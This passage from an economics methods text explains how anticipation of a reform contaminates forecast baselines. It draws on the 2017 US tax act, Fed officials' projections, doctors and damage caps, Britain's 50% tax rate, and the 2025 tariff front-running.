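| Federal Reserve officials, median | 2.1 (summer 2017) | 2.7 (spring 2018) | 0.6 |
| IMF | 2.3 (October 2017) | 2.9 (April 2018) | 0.6 |
| OECD | 2.5 (November 2017) | 2.9 (March 2018) | 0.4 |

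(The first three rows measure growth from the fourth quarter of 2017 to the fourth quarter of 2018, and the last two compare whole years. The choice can matter as much as a tax cut. In July 2017, the IMF's forecast for 2018 was 2.1% by the whole-year measure and 2.3% by the other.)

An evaluator can use these jumps to estimate how much of the law's effect the earlier forecast already included. If a forecaster gave the law a probability p of passing and expected it to change the outcome by b, her forecast already included p·b, and she adds the remaining (1 − p)b when it passes. If p was 30% and the whole Blue Chip jump of 0.5 points came from the law, b was about 0.7 points and the earlier forecast included about 0.2 points of the law's expected effect. The weak point is assuming that the whole jump came from the law.

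CBO (2018) breaks down its own forecast revision, and the tax act accounts for only part of it. CBO is a useful case because its rules had kept the act out of its June 2017 forecast, so its April 2018 forecast added the full effect. CBO estimates that the act adds 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2018, and that two spending laws from February and March 2018 raise that year's GDP by another 0.3%. Together these make 0.6 points, less than half of the 1.3-point revision, although CBO also writes that the revisions for 2018 and 2019 are mostly due to fiscal policy.

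The difference arises largely because the 0.3s are based on whole years and the 1.3 on fourth quarters. CBO expects the tax act and the spending laws each to raise GDP by 0.3% in 2018 and 0.6% in 2019, so each effect should be somewhere near 0.45% by the end of 2018. On this rough calculation, fiscal policy explains about 0.9 of the 1.3 points, and the tax act explains half of that. An evaluator who attributed the whole revision to the tax act would overstate CBO's estimate of its effect nearly threefold.

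The remaining 0.4 points have several sources. The economy grew by 2.6% over the four quarters of 2017, rather than the 2.2% CBO had expected. Share prices and the world economy were also stronger than it had projected, government statisticians had revised their data, and CBO had changed how it projects the labour force. CBO counts the higher share prices as a change in underlying conditions, separate from the reform, but investors had bid them up partly because they expected a tax cut.

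Data revisions can be mistaken for an effect of the law, as the projections of corporate tax receipts show. Hassett pointed out that CBO had raised its projection of these receipts over 2018–2027 by $476 billion, more than the $409 billion he gave as the law's cost before any effect on the economy. He suggested that one could have predicted the increase from the law's passage alone. But CBO attributes its new income projections partly to data published in July 2017, five months before the law, which showed that corporate profits were much higher than earlier figures had indicated.

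The Blue Chip jump is just as hard to interpret. If the panel had agreed with CBO about both the tax act and the spending laws, and had expected none of them, it should have raised its forecast by about 0.9 points, but it raised it by only 0.5. Perhaps by November many panellists had already included the tax cut, which most of NABE's forecasters then expected within months. Or perhaps they expected the new laws to have a smaller effect than CBO estimated. In a comparison CBO published, both CBO and Goldman Sachs put the tax act's effect on 2018 GDP at 0.3%, while Macroeconomic Advisers, a forecasting firm, put it at 0.1%. The first explanation implies that expectations of the reform badly contaminated the November forecast, while the second implies that the forecast may have been nearly free of them.

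Forecast paths are more useful for ruling out extreme claims. In 2019, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the TCJA had added 1.4 points to growth in 2018. Kopp and colleagues calculate that this implies growth of 1.8% without the law, and object that forecasts were well above 2% for much of 2017. Anyone defending the 1.8% would have to argue that a Blue Chip forecast of about 2.35% included 0.55 points of growth from the expected reform. If the panel put the probability of reform at 30%, it would have had to believe that the law would add 1.8 points, more than the Council claimed.

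The objection is weaker against CBO's forecast, which excluded the law by rule and, at 2.0%, was only 0.2 points above the Council's implied baseline. But CBO made that forecast before the strong second half of 2017, so it was probably too low for reasons unrelated to tax.

### Forecasts that follow the odds

An evaluator can learn more from a forecast's path by comparing it with a measure of how likely the reform was. Furno does this with share analysts' forecasts of growth in companies' capital spending in 2018, taken from IBES, a database that covers mostly large companies. He finds a strong correlation between these forecasts and the PredictIt odds, which were lowest, at about 30%, in the summer of 2017.

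For Furno, this correlation suggests that the beliefs of forecasters and bettors moved together, so forecasts from the summer are the least likely to include the reform. That is a good reason to prefer them to forecasts from the previous winter or the following autumn. But the correlation also suggests that analysts were including the reform in their forecasts, since analysts who ignored it would have had no reason to follow the odds. The odds never fell to zero, so the summer forecasts probably still included some of the expected effect.

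Furno gives no figure for how far the forecasts moved. A correlation measures only how closely two series move together, so it can't show this. Forecasts that rise by 0.1 points for every ten-point rise in the odds can have the same correlation with the odds as forecasts that rise by a full point.

With the underlying data, an evaluator could estimate the size of the anticipation effect and remove it from the forecast. If each forecast equals B + p·b, plotting forecasts against probabilities gives a straight line with slope b. Its height at p = 0 is B, the forecast free of expectations about the reform. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts forecast capital-spending growth of 5.5% when the odds of reform are 90% and 4.0% when they are 30%. The forecast fell by 1.5 points as the odds fell by 60, so a further fall of 30 would lower it by 0.75, to 3.25%. If spending then grows by 8%,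 the estimated effect of the reform is 4.75 points, compared with 4.0 points using the summer forecast.

One assumption behind this calculation is that the relation stays linear down to zero odds of reform. The evaluator can't check this, because there are no forecasts from when the odds were below about 30%. The assumption may not hold. If analysts forecast the single most likely future, they would have left out a reform with a 30% chance. The summer forecast of 4.0% would then already be free of expectations about the reform, and correcting it would introduce an error.

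The probability used must also be the one the analysts assigned to a tax cut in time to affect 2018. The PredictIt contract probably expired in December 2017, so its price fell partly because time was running out. Suppose that in the summer the analysts still saw a 60% chance of such a cut. Their forecast then fell by 1.5 points for a drop of only 30 points in the probability, so going from 60% to zero takes off another 3 points. With the same two published forecasts, the clean forecast is now 1.0% instead of 3.25%, and the estimated contamination is four times as large.

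The method also requires that nothing else that moves with the odds changes the forecast. In the autumn of 2017, the odds rose as Congress took up the bill, and the economy was also doing better than forecasters had expected. Fitting a line through those months would mix the effect of the good economic news with that of the reform, making b too large and B too low. The content of the reform also changed. In September, its drafters promised that firms could deduct the full cost of equipment for at least five years, which could raise forecasts of capital spending even if analysts thought the reform no more likely than before.

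The odds fell and then rose, passing through levels such as 50% twice, so an evaluator can test whether anything else moved the forecasts by comparing two dates with the same odds. If only the odds mattered, the forecasts on those dates should be equal. If the autumn forecast is a point higher, something else has raised it by a point, and she can allow for that before she fits the line. She should also give analysts time to react, since many revise their numbers only when companies report their results.

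The same method gives a very different answer for GDP. The Blue Chip forecast for 2018 stayed within a range of about 0.1 points for most of 2017, while the odds dropped by 60 points or more. Taken literally, this means the summer's 30% odds added at most 0.05 points to the forecast. Hassett's explanation for the low forecasts, that media coverage of the administration's plans was pessimistic, does not fit this pattern well. If pessimism had kept the forecasts down in the summer, they should have been higher in the winter, when bettors thought a corporate tax cut was almost certain.

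Analysts' forecasts could follow the odds while GDP forecasts did not, because business investment makes up only about 13% of American GDP. Contamination of 0.75 points in forecasts of capital spending, as in the invented example, would add only 0.1 points to a forecast of GDP growth. Forecasters such as Capital Economics also moved their expected stimulus from 2017 to 2018 as hopes of an early tax cut faded. This would have raised forecasts for 2018 as the odds fell, and kept the Blue Chip number steady even if many panellists never stopped expecting the reform.

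### Officials who included a tax cut and officials who did not

Comparing forecasters with one another on a single date avoids most of these difficulties, because they have all seen the same economic news. The best example is the split among Federal Reserve officials in December 2016, when nine of them put a change in fiscal policy into their projections and eight did not. Don Kim, an adviser on the Federal Reserve's staff, briefed the meeting on the projections. His charts, which the Federal Reserve released in the same file as Potter's, give each group's average revisions since September, in percentage points:

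| Projection | Nine who included a change | Eight who did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth in 2017 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| GDP growth in 2018 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| GDP growth in 2019 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Unemployment rate, end of 2018 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Unemployment rate, end of 2019 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Interest rate, end of 2018 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Interest rate, end of 2019 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

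Using revisions instead of the projections themselves removes any lasting difference in outlook between the groups, because an official who is always optimistic about growth was optimistic in September too. The remaining difference is mostly the effect of the fiscal assumption, which is p·b for the nine.

The charts also give the spread of revisions within each group, which allows a rough test of whether chance could explain the difference between the groups. For growth in 2018, the difference of 0.13 points is more than three times its standard error of about 0.04, but for 2017, the difference of 0.08 points is smaller than its standard error. The officials who included a change disagreed much more about 2017 than about 2018, presumably because they differed on how soon a tax cut could take effect.

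The officials decided for themselves whether to include a change, so those who did may have become more optimistic after the election for other reasons, such as the prospect of lighter regulation. However, the charts show that over the same period the nine lowered their projections of unemployment at the end of 2017 by 0.06 points and the eight by 0.09. A tax cut would have had little time to work by then, so the similar revisions suggest that the two groups read the recent data in much the same way.

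Despite this split, the officials' median projection for growth in 2018 was 2.0% in both September and December. The average revision across all 17 officials was 0.06 percentage points, which rounding to the nearest tenth can hide, and the median depends only on the official in the middle. The medians for 2017 and 2019 each rose by 0.1 points. An evaluator who followed only the 2018 median, the natural choice for studying the TCJA, would have seen no revision in December, when nine of the 17 officials added a fiscal change to their forecasts.

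The Federal Reserve staff's forecast for 2018 also stayed at 2.0% when they added a tax cut to it. Between September and December, the staff lowered their forecast for 2017 from 2.4% to 2.2% and raised the one for 2019 from 1.7% to 1.8%. Total growth over the three years therefore fell from 6.1% to 6.0%, even though the staff put the tax cut's direct effect at 0.7% of GDP. Some of the decline may predate the election, since the minutes describe growth as slightly higher than in the staff's November forecast, but most of the tax cut's expected effect does not appear in the totals.

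### How interest rates and the dollar hide a tax cut

Between the November and December meetings, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 0.64 percentage points to 2.47%, the dollar gained 2.9% against a broad set of currencies, and share prices rose by 7%. Investors told the Federal Reserve that these moves were mainly due to expected changes in spending and taxes. Higher yields and a stronger dollar lower a growth forecast, while higher share prices raise it by making households wealthier.

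The staff's briefing charts suggest that the offset may have been too large. In them, the staff discuss why the dollar might have risen by more than expected fiscal policy implied. One of their explanations is that investors expected a bigger package than the staff did. If so, the staff's forecast combined the stimulus from a modest tax cut with the drag from a larger one. The net contamination could then be negative, in which case the forecast would be below the no-reform baseline and the outcome gap would overstate the reform's effect.

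The projections of the eight officials who assumed no fiscal change are not a clean baseline either. Any who used current bond yields and the current dollar included some of the drag from the expected tax cut but none of the stimulus. The 0.13-point difference between the groups measures what the fiscal assumption added, but it excludes whatever both groups took from the markets.

Evaluators are more likely to find traces of an expected reform in forecasts of interest rates than in forecasts of growth. The nine officials raised their projection of the Federal Reserve's interest rate for the end of 2018 about twice as much as their projection of growth. The higher rate offsets part of the tax cut's effect on growth, which makes the reform harder to detect in the growth forecast but not in the rate forecast. Forecasts of exchange rates, budget deficits and the components of GDP can also reveal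 an expected reform.

Evaluators rarely have the comparison between groups when they need it. In January 2017, the minutes showed only that "about half" of the officials had begun to allow for more expansionary fiscal policy (ThinkAdvisor, *Fed Officials Endorse Gradual Rate Hikes*, 2017). The Federal Reserve releases the group averages with its full meeting records, about five years later, so Kopp and colleagues could not have used them in 2019. Survey organisers could provide the same evidence immediately by asking each panellist whether her forecast includes the reform and publishing separate medians for the two groups.

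### Placebo checks

An evaluator can check whether any pattern she finds also appears in forecasts that the reform should not have affected. Economists call this a placebo check. If forecasts for other countries moved the same way, the cause was probably something other than the reform.

The IMF's July 2017 update makes a good test, because the IMF disclosed the reason for its American revision, so an evaluator can see whether a placebo check would have pointed to the right answer. Since April, the IMF had changed its growth forecasts for 2018 as follows:

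| Country | Revision to growth in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|
| United States | −0.4 |
| Canada | −0.1 |
| Japan, United Kingdom, Mexico, India, Russia | 0.0 |
| Germany, France | 0.1 |
| Italy, China | 0.2 |
| Spain | 0.3 |
| Brazil | −0.4 |

The American cut was clearly not part of a worldwide downgrade. Forecasts for the seven other advanced economies in the table rose by just under 0.1 points on average, so the American forecast fell by about half a point relative to them. An evaluator who knew nothing about the IMF's assumptions would have been right to look for an American cause, but she could not have identified it as tax policy from this comparison. Brazil's forecast fell by just as much because of weak domestic demand and political uncertainty, and weak American growth in the first quarter was another possible reason for the American cut.

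She can narrow down the cause by comparing years within the same forecast. The IMF cut its US forecast by 0.2 points for 2017 and by 0.4 for 2018. News of a weak first quarter should mainly lower the forecast for 2017, while removing an assumed tax cut whose effects would mostly have come later should mainly lower the one for 2018. The larger cut for 2018 fits the IMF's explanation.

Other countries make poor placebos if the reform affects them too. Canada and Mexico sell much of their output to the United States, so if the IMF had expected large spillovers from the American stimulus, its forecasts for both countries should have dropped when it removed the stimulus from its assumptions, but they barely moved. Hassett, however, cited an analysis by his Council in which an American tax cut worth 1% of GDP raises growth in the European Union by 0.8% in the following year. If forecasters had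 believed that, every European forecast would have included some of the TCJA's expected effect, and comparing the United States with Europe would have hidden much of the contamination.

The IMF's later revisions suggest that it expected much smaller spillovers. By Hassett's account, it raised its forecast of world growth in 2018 by 0.2 points between October 2017 and April 2018, and attributed about half of that, or 0.1 points, to American fiscal policy. The United States produces roughly 15% of world output by the IMF's measure, so the 0.6-point upgrade to US growth adds about 0.09 points to world growth. Even if only part of that upgrade was fiscal, little of the 0.1 points is left for spillovers to other countries.

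Kopp and colleagues use other countries to check for worldwide shocks. Private investment in the United States came in 2.2% above the autumn 2017 forecast, while in Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Japan it was broadly in line with forecasts or below them. This comparison tests for other shocks, the ε in the outcome gap, but it cannot show whether forecasters anticipated the reform, the p·b term. If they had already included half of the TCJA's effect in their American numbers, the American gap would be smaller, the foreign gaps would be the same, and the comparison would still show no sign of a worldwide shock.

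Business investment in 2018 was 4.7% above the autumn forecast, while housing investment fell short. A general boom in demand would probably have lifted both, so the contrast suggests something specific to business. However, housing is not a true placebo, because the TCJA also limited deductions for mortgage interest and property taxes. CBO expects the law to reduce housing investment in every year to 2028. The shortfall could therefore be an effect of the law, or of the higher interest rates that also slowed housing that year.

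To test for anticipation, an evaluator would have to follow the forecasts for business and housing investment before the law passed. General optimism about the economy should raise both, whereas an expected business tax cut should raise the business forecast and leave the housing forecast flat or lower. She could also compare the forecasts for equipment with those for offices and factories, since most buildings did not qualify for the full deduction that the law gave to equipment. But Kopp and colleagues find that the oil industry accounts for virtually all the growth in structures investment in 2017 and 2018, so she would first have to remove oil wells and drilling from the figures.

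## When behaviour changes before the reform

A forecaster who never thinks about a reform can still produce a bad baseline, because people who expect the reform change their behaviour early, which changes the data she starts from. The size of the error depends on how much activity people shift and how she interprets the latest figures.

Suppose investment would be 100 a year without a reform, and the reform adds 5 in its first year. If nobody acts early, a forecaster who expects no change from the previous year predicts 100, investment is 105, and the outcome gap is the correct 5. Now suppose firms hear of the reform a year ahead and postpone 4 of their investment until it takes effect. The forecaster sees 96 and predicts 96 for the next year, but firms invest 109, because they add the postponed 4 as well as the reform's 5, and the gap is 13. If firms instead bring 4 forward, the forecaster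 sees 104 and predicts 104, but they invest only 101, and the gap is −3.

| What firms do in the year before the reform | Investment that year | Forecast for the next year | Outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Postpone 4 | 96 | 96 | 109 | 13 |
| Bring 4 forward | 104 | 104 | 101 | −3 |

The reform raises total investment over the two years by 5 in every row. When firms shift 4 between the years, the gap between forecast and outcome is wrong by 8, because the shift moves the forecast by 4 in one direction and the outcome by 4 in the other.

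To allow for different readings of the latest figures, let s be the amount postponed (negative if firms bring it forward) and k the share of the change in the latest figures that she carries into her forecast. If she gives the reform no weight, she forecasts B − k·s. The outcome is B + β + s, where β here leaves out activity that only moved between years. So

G = β + (1 + k)·s

In the table, k is one. A forecaster who treats the weak year as temporary predicts 100, so k is zero and the gap after a postponement is 9. A forecaster who extrapolates a rise from 100 to 104 predicts 108, so k is two and the gap is −7.

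A forecaster who realises that firms will make up the 4 they postponed predicts 104, so k is −1 and the gap is exactly 5. Her forecast is 4 above the no-reform baseline, but the outcome includes the same 4, so it cancels out of the gap. Knowing that others expect a reform can therefore make her forecast a better baseline, although expecting the reform's own effect makes it a worse one.

An expected tax cut can make people postpone income and make deductible purchases sooner. A firm that deducts the full cost of a $100 machine saves $35 in tax when the rate is 35% but only $21 when it is 21%.

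Some changes people make in anticipation of a reform last after it takes effect. A doctor who moves to a state because she expects a friendlier law will probably stay after it passes. Suppose the reform permanently raises the number of doctors from 100 to 105, but 4 of the 5 arrive a year early. The forecaster then predicts 104 and the outcome is 105, so the gap is 1 rather than the full effect of 5.

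### How postponed income got into a current-law forecast

Current-law rules set p to zero, but they don't remove the effects of what taxpayers have already done in anticipation of a reform. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2017* (2017) puts federal receipts for the first eight months of the fiscal year $60 billion to $70 billion below what the agency had expected in January. Most of the shortfall was in tax payments on 2016 activity. CBO suggests that incomes may have grown less than expected in 2016, or that taxpayers may have moved more income than expected into later years because they thought Congress would cut tax rates.

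Investors had good reason to delay selling. The Tax Policy Center compared the top tax rate on long-term capital gains, 23.8%, with the 16.5% that House Republicans had proposed in June 2016. An investor with a gain of $100,000 could hope to save $7,300 by selling later. An analyst quoted by The Washington Times (2017) pointed out that CBO projected a 10% fall in capital gains for 2016 even though share prices had risen. Congress eventually left those rates unchanged, so these investors had reacted to a tax cut that was never enacted.

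CBO's *An Update to the Budget and Economic Outlook* (June 2017) lowered the agency's estimate of 2017 revenue by $89 billion. CBO also expected especially strong growth in income tax receipts in 2018, partly because taxpayers would by then have sold some of the assets they had held on to in anticipation of a tax cut. The forecast included this rebound even though it had to assume that no tax cut would happen.

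If CBO judged the size of that rebound correctly, the rebound doesn't distort the comparison, because actual revenue includes it too. But CBO couldn't yet explain most of the shortfall, and it assumed that the unexplained weakness would fade over several years. This was the main reason for technical changes that took $257 billion off projected revenue for 2018–2027, mostly before 2023. If part of the unexplained weakness was also postponed income, CBO projected continued weakness where it should have projected a rebound, and its revenue forecast for 2018 was too low. Comparing actual revenue with that forecast would then understate how much revenue the TCJA cost.

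CBO tried to keep other people's expectations about fiscal policy out of its interest rate projections. Investors and private forecasters had raised their projections of long-term rates, but CBO thought much of the increase probably came from expected changes in fiscal policy, so it raised its own projection only slightly. However, it also listed stock market gains as one of the things supporting consumer spending, and mentioned no similar adjustment for the part of those gains that came from hopes of a tax cut.

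### Fiscal foresight

Economists call people's advance knowledge of tax changes fiscal foresight. Leeper, Walker and Yang (2008), in *Fiscal Foresight*, trace it to two delays. The legislative lag runs from when a tax law is proposed to when it passes, and the implementation lag from when it is signed to when it takes effect. Together they last from a couple of months to two years or more. During that time, people know something about future taxes that is missing from the analyst's data on tax rates, output and investment.

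One might hope to work out what people knew from how they behaved. Leeper and colleagues show why this usually fails, and a simplified version of their argument needs only one equation. Suppose each quarter t brings news, n, of a tax change two quarters away. People react weakly at first, because the change is distant, and fully a quarter later. Investment then moves by

x(t) = θ·n(t) + n(t−1), with θ between zero and one

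An analyst who knows last quarter's news can subtract it from x(t) and divide by θ to find this quarter's. But she has to assume a value for the first quarter's news, and if θ is one half, each division doubles the error. An error of 1 in the first quarter becomes 2 in the next, then 4, then 8.

Standard statistical methods avoid this explosion by assuming the reverse pattern, in which people react fully to new information and weakly to last quarter's. Both patterns produce the same variances and correlations in x, so the analyst can't tell from the data which is right. The "news" she then recovers blends many quarters' real news, and she treats as a surprise something people acted on long before. A forecasting model built on the same data has the same weakness, because it can't distinguish a fall in investment ahead of a tax cut from one caused by weak demand.

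Yang (2005), in *Quantifying Tax Effects Under Policy Foresight*, simulated a standard growth model and found that even one quarter of foresight can substantially distort estimates that assume none. She also found that, before they take effect, expected changes in capital taxes and in labour taxes have opposite effects on investment, work and output. The TCJA cut both taxes, so in a model like hers the early responses would partly cancel in the economy-wide figures for 2017, though not necessarily in those for any one industry.

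The distortion affects anything an analyst infers from pre-reform data. Chemla and Hennessy (2021), in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, consider firms that borrowed less because they expected the 2017 tax cut to make interest deductions worth less. An analyst who ignores this expectation must explain the low borrowing another way, and in their calibrated example she concludes that bankruptcy is eight times as costly as it really is.

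How much people act early varies a lot. Steigerwald and Stuart, cited by Leeper and colleagues, inferred from investment that firms foresaw the tax changes of 1954, 1962 and 1981 about four and a half months ahead, and the 1986 reform more than sixteen months ahead. That reform raised the top rate on capital gains from 20% to 28% from 1987, and investors rushed to sell first. Realised gains rose from $172 billion in 1985 to $328 billion in 1986, so anyone who forecast 1987 from the 1986 figure started far too high. The tax cuts of 2001 had the opposite effect because Congress phased them in, which gave firms and workers a reason to delay production until rates fell. House and Shapiro calculate that ending the phase-in accounted for about half of the rebound in GDP in mid-2003.

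Poterba looked for early changes in consumer spending around five American tax laws and found little. He called the result tentative because he tested for changes in the month Congress passed each law, and this test could easily miss people who adjusted gradually.

### Doctors who moved before the law changed

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, estimate how much early action can change the measured effect of a reform. They study American states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish a defendant. A cap lowers the risk of practising medicine, so it should attract doctors. They use yearly counts of doctors from 1980 to 2001 in the specialties that patients sue most often. They compare the change in doctors per head in states that adopted a cap with the change in states that did not, over the five years before adoption and the four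 years after.

The number of doctors began to rise well before the caps. Economists usually take such a pattern as a warning that the reform was a response to the trend, or that both had a common cause. Malani and Reif argue instead that doctors were anticipating the caps, and they base this mostly on the caps' history. Doctors' lobbies had concentrated on other reforms, and most of the caps applied to every industry. One wave of caps followed a well-publicised case in which a jury awarded a woman $2.7 million in punitive damages after she spilled hot McDonald's coffee on herself.

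The direction of the trend also suggests that doctors anticipated the caps. If a state limits liability to stop doctors leaving, their number should fall beforehand, as it did in states that capped total damages, but here it was rising. If business-friendly states simply attracted both doctors and caps, the rise should have continued after adoption, but it stopped. Doctors also had reason to expect the caps. In the four years before Pennsylvania adopted its cap in January 1997, its two largest newspapers published 84 articles that mentioned tort reform, the general name for such laws.

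Malani and Reif admit that none of this is a clean test of anticipation. A common cause that pushed up the number of doctors and then faded just as the cap arrived would produce the same pattern. Still, their argument makes anticipation plausible enough that an evaluator should not assume there was none.

The choice of explanation changes the estimate because a standard before-and-after comparison uses the years before adoption as its baseline. Suppose a state starts with 100 doctors, has 101 on average in the five years before a cap because some came early, and has 102 afterwards. The comparison finds an effect of 1, half the real one. Malani and Reif's preferred estimates, which allow for each state's own trend and omit states whose caps were aimed at medicine, follow this pattern:

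| What the model assumes | Effect after adoption | Effect one year before |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts early | 1.1% | None, by assumption |
| A separate early effect in each of the last four years | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| An early effect that shrinks by a constant factor with each year of distance | 2.2% to 2.6% | 1.4% to 1.9% |

In the last model, the effect k years before adoption is the full effect times θ to the power k, and Malani and Reif estimate θ at 0.64 to 0.74. At the lower estimate, the full effect is 2.2 points. A forecaster who started from the number of doctors one year before a cap would already have 1.4 of those points in her data. The outcome gap would be the remaining 0.8 points, little more than a third of the effect.

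The doubling is uncertain because the differences between the models are not statistically significant, and the last model needs a proxy for expectations that nobody recorded. Malani and Reif get their larger effects when they use later counts of doctors as the proxy, but with earlier counts the effect drops to 0.3% and they can't distinguish it from zero.

### Business investment at the end of 2017

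Kopp and colleagues find that American private investment was already above the autumn forecast in the last quarter of 2017. They report that the president's Council of Economic Advisers attributed this to firms moving investment forward on the news that Congress would backdate the full deduction for equipment to September. These firms could also deduct the cost at the old 35% tax rate.

Kopp and colleagues give no separate figure for this early investment, but one can be estimated from their other results. By the end of 2018, business investment was about 4.5% above the forecast level, but its growth during 2018 was only 3.5 percentage points higher than forecast, so investment must already have been about 1% above the forecast when the year began. Strong demand or later data revisions may account for some of that gap, so 1% is a rough upper limit on the effect of the backdating.

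The rush to invest came too late to distort the forecasts that evaluators use. The IMF compiled its autumn numbers from information available by 18 September, nine days before the joint framework, and the SPF panel had answered in August. Only forecasts from the very end of 2017 or later could start from the inflated figures. The early investment does affect how an evaluator should calculate the gap. She counts it as part of the reform's effect if she compares levels at the end of 2018, but comparing growth during 2018 puts it in the baseline and leaves out about a fifth of the total.

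### Income moved ahead of Britain's 50% tax rate

In April 2009, the British government announced that it would tax incomes above £150,000 at 50% from April 2010, up from 40%. That left high earners almost a year to take dividends and bonuses early. In OBR's *The additional rate of income tax*, written with the March 2012 budget, the agency concludes from tax returns that they moved at least £16 billion of income into the 2009–10 tax year. The shift changed the tax they owed as follows:

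| Tax year | Effect of the shift on tax owed (£ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2009–10 | +6.1 |
| 2010–11 | −5.0 |
| 2011–12 | −1.4 |
| 2012–13 | −0.6 |

The shift alone made tax receipts £11.1 billion lower in the first year of the 50% rate than in the year before. The OBR estimates that, apart from the shift, the higher rate would raise £0.6 billion in 2012–13. Comparing the two years would therefore have suggested that the higher rate lost a large amount of revenue, when it was estimated to raise a small amount.

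The shift distorted several official forecasts, partly because people who file tax returns pay months after the tax year ends. The government's March 2010 costing of the new rate left out the shift. According to the OBR's *The impact of forestalling on income tax receipts*, its June 2010 forecast allowed for only about £1 billion from the shift in tax paid through returns. Those receipts were above forecast in 2010–11 and below it in 2011–12. In November 2011, the OBR still expected far more from the payments due in January and February than taxpayers paid. Its March 2012 forecast was the first to use the evidence from tax returns.

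This also complicates the evaluation of the next reform. In March 2012 the government announced a cut in the top rate to 45% from April 2013. An evaluator would normally use the last OBR forecast before the announcement, from November 2011. But that forecast still contained errors caused by income brought forward into 2009–10, and it overestimated the revenue from the 50% rate. An evaluator who used it uncorrected would blame the 2013 cut for a shortfall that began before the cut was announced.

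High earners then did the reverse and postponed income until the rate fell. The OBR expected them to move about £6.25 billion from 2012–13 into 2013–14, which would lower the tax they owed by £3.4 billion in the first year and raise it by £3.3 billion in the second. When the figures came out, the finance minister, George Osborne, pointed to an £8 billion rise in revenue from top-rate taxpayers. Full Fact's *Did cutting the 50p rate of tax raise £8 billion?* accepts the figure but not the conclusion, because postponed income had made the first year artificially low and the second artificially high. On the OBR's original estimates, postponement alone would account for £6.7 billion of the difference. (It later found that the postponement had cost £1.7 billion in tax withheld from pay in 2012–13, and not the £2.4 billion it first assumed, so the true share was probably lower.)

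### Imports before the 2025 tariffs

American importers expected President Trump to announce new tariffs on 2 April 2025, and they stocked up. NISA's *Tariff Frontrunning Propels Imports to a Record High* dates the surge from December 2024 and puts total goods imports in March, including ordinary trade, at a record $343 billion. Reason reports that economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate importers avoided $12.6 billion in tariffs by acting early.

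The rush also raised growth in the countries that sold the goods. *Racing Against Tariffs* (de Soyres, Goernemann and Machol, 2025) shows that net exports added more than one percentage point to the euro area's annualised growth in the first quarter, compared with the usual tenth of a point or so. In Taiwan they added almost ten points. Exporters met part of the demand from their existing stocks. Across countries, each extra point from net exports came with a fall of about 0.4 points in the contribution from inventories, so GDP growth rose by less than the contribution from net exports.

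Forecasts that started from first-quarter data are therefore risky baselines for measuring the tariffs' effects, even if they assumed no tariffs. A forecaster who treated Europe's strong first quarter as normal growth would predict too much output for the rest of 2025, and an evaluator using that forecast would count the end of the rush as damage from the tariffs. Forecasts from later that year have the same problem. Trump paused many of the tariffs until August, and the Center for Global Development finds that importers kept buying early through July.

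Which forecasts are most at risk depends on the product and the country. According to de Soyres and colleagues, American imports of chemicals from the euro area jumped in March and fell back in April, while imports of Taiwanese computer equipment kept climbing. Canada's exports to the United States had already peaked in January. Buyers don't always rush to import before a tariff. The Kansas City Fed found no sign that American buyers hurried to import Chinese steel and aluminium after the government announced higher tariffs in May 2024, even though these did not take effect until September.

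### Dropping the period just before the reform

The usual remedy, which Celli and colleagues also advise, is to drop the data from the period when people may already have reacted. In the investment example, the evaluator ignores the distorted year and predicts 100 from the year before it. If firms postponed 4, the gap is 9 instead of 13, and if they brought 4 forward, it is 1 instead of −3. Dropping the year halves the error in both cases. To remove the rest, the evaluator has to add the two years together, so that the shifted investment cancels out, or wait for a later year in which firms have finished catching up.

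Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, reach the same conclusion about the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. They find that American firms began to import more about four quarters before a tariff rose. In their model, imports climb 30% above normal before the tariff and eventually settle 8.5% below it. An evaluator who measured the long-run fall from the last quarter before the tariff would compare 91.5 with 130, where normal is 100, and report a drop of about 30%, more than three times the true figure. If she measured from before the government opened its trade investigation, she would get the long-run effect right but still overstate the short-run effect, because firms order very little while they use up their stocks.

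The remedy requires knowing when people began to react, and often there is no single date. In the US-China trade war, the largest group of Chinese goods faced a tariff from September 2018. By then, importers had seen the investigation open in August 2017, the president order tariffs in March 2018, and two other groups of goods hit by tariffs in July and August. Imports surged in March and again just before the September tariff. Carreras-Valle and Lee measure everything from the day that tariff took effect rather than choose among the earlier dates.

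For the TCJA, the right cutoff depends on the outcome. Investors may have been delaying sales of shares in 2016, so an evaluator of capital gains revenue would have to drop that year as well as 2017. Companies had no firm promise about the equipment deduction until the autumn of 2017, so an evaluator of equipment investment might need to drop only the last few months of that year. Using the earlier cutoff for both outcomes would discard more than a year of useful investment data.

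Malani and Reif's results show that when the reaction starts before the data do, the estimated effect can keep rising as more pre-reform years are taken out of the baseline. Giving a pre-reform year its own effect in the model takes it out of the baseline, much as dropping it would. Without state trends, their estimate of the effect on the number of doctors is 7.1% with every year in the baseline, and it rises to 7.4%, 8.0%, 8.3% and 8.9% as they take out one, two, three and four years. If the early effect shrinks with each year before adoption as slowly as their highest estimate of θ implies, the cap has already raised the number of doctors by about 0.6% five years before adoption, out of a full effect of 2.6%.

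Dropping the early period can also discard real consequences of a reform. Malani and Reif mention research by Lueck and Michael on landowners who killed endangered animals on their land because they expected a law that would stop them building there. An evaluator who compares the years after the law with a baseline from before the killing correctly counts the dead animals against the law. If she drops the years of the killing and takes her baseline from the day the law took effect, she credits the law with protecting the survivors but leaves out the animals killed in anticipation of it.

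An evaluator who can't date the first reactions can still drop periods one at a time, working back from the reform, and see whether her estimate levels off. If it does, that is some evidence that she has gone back far enough. If it keeps moving, as it does for the doctors, no cutoff within her data is safe, and she will have to bound the remaining bias.

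## Choosing the date of the forecast

Using an earlier forecast usually removes anticipation of the reform, as using earlier data does. But an older forecast is less accurate, because its author knew less about the economy and more unrelated events happen between the forecast and the outcome. An evaluator has to weigh the error from anticipation against the error from using an older forecast.

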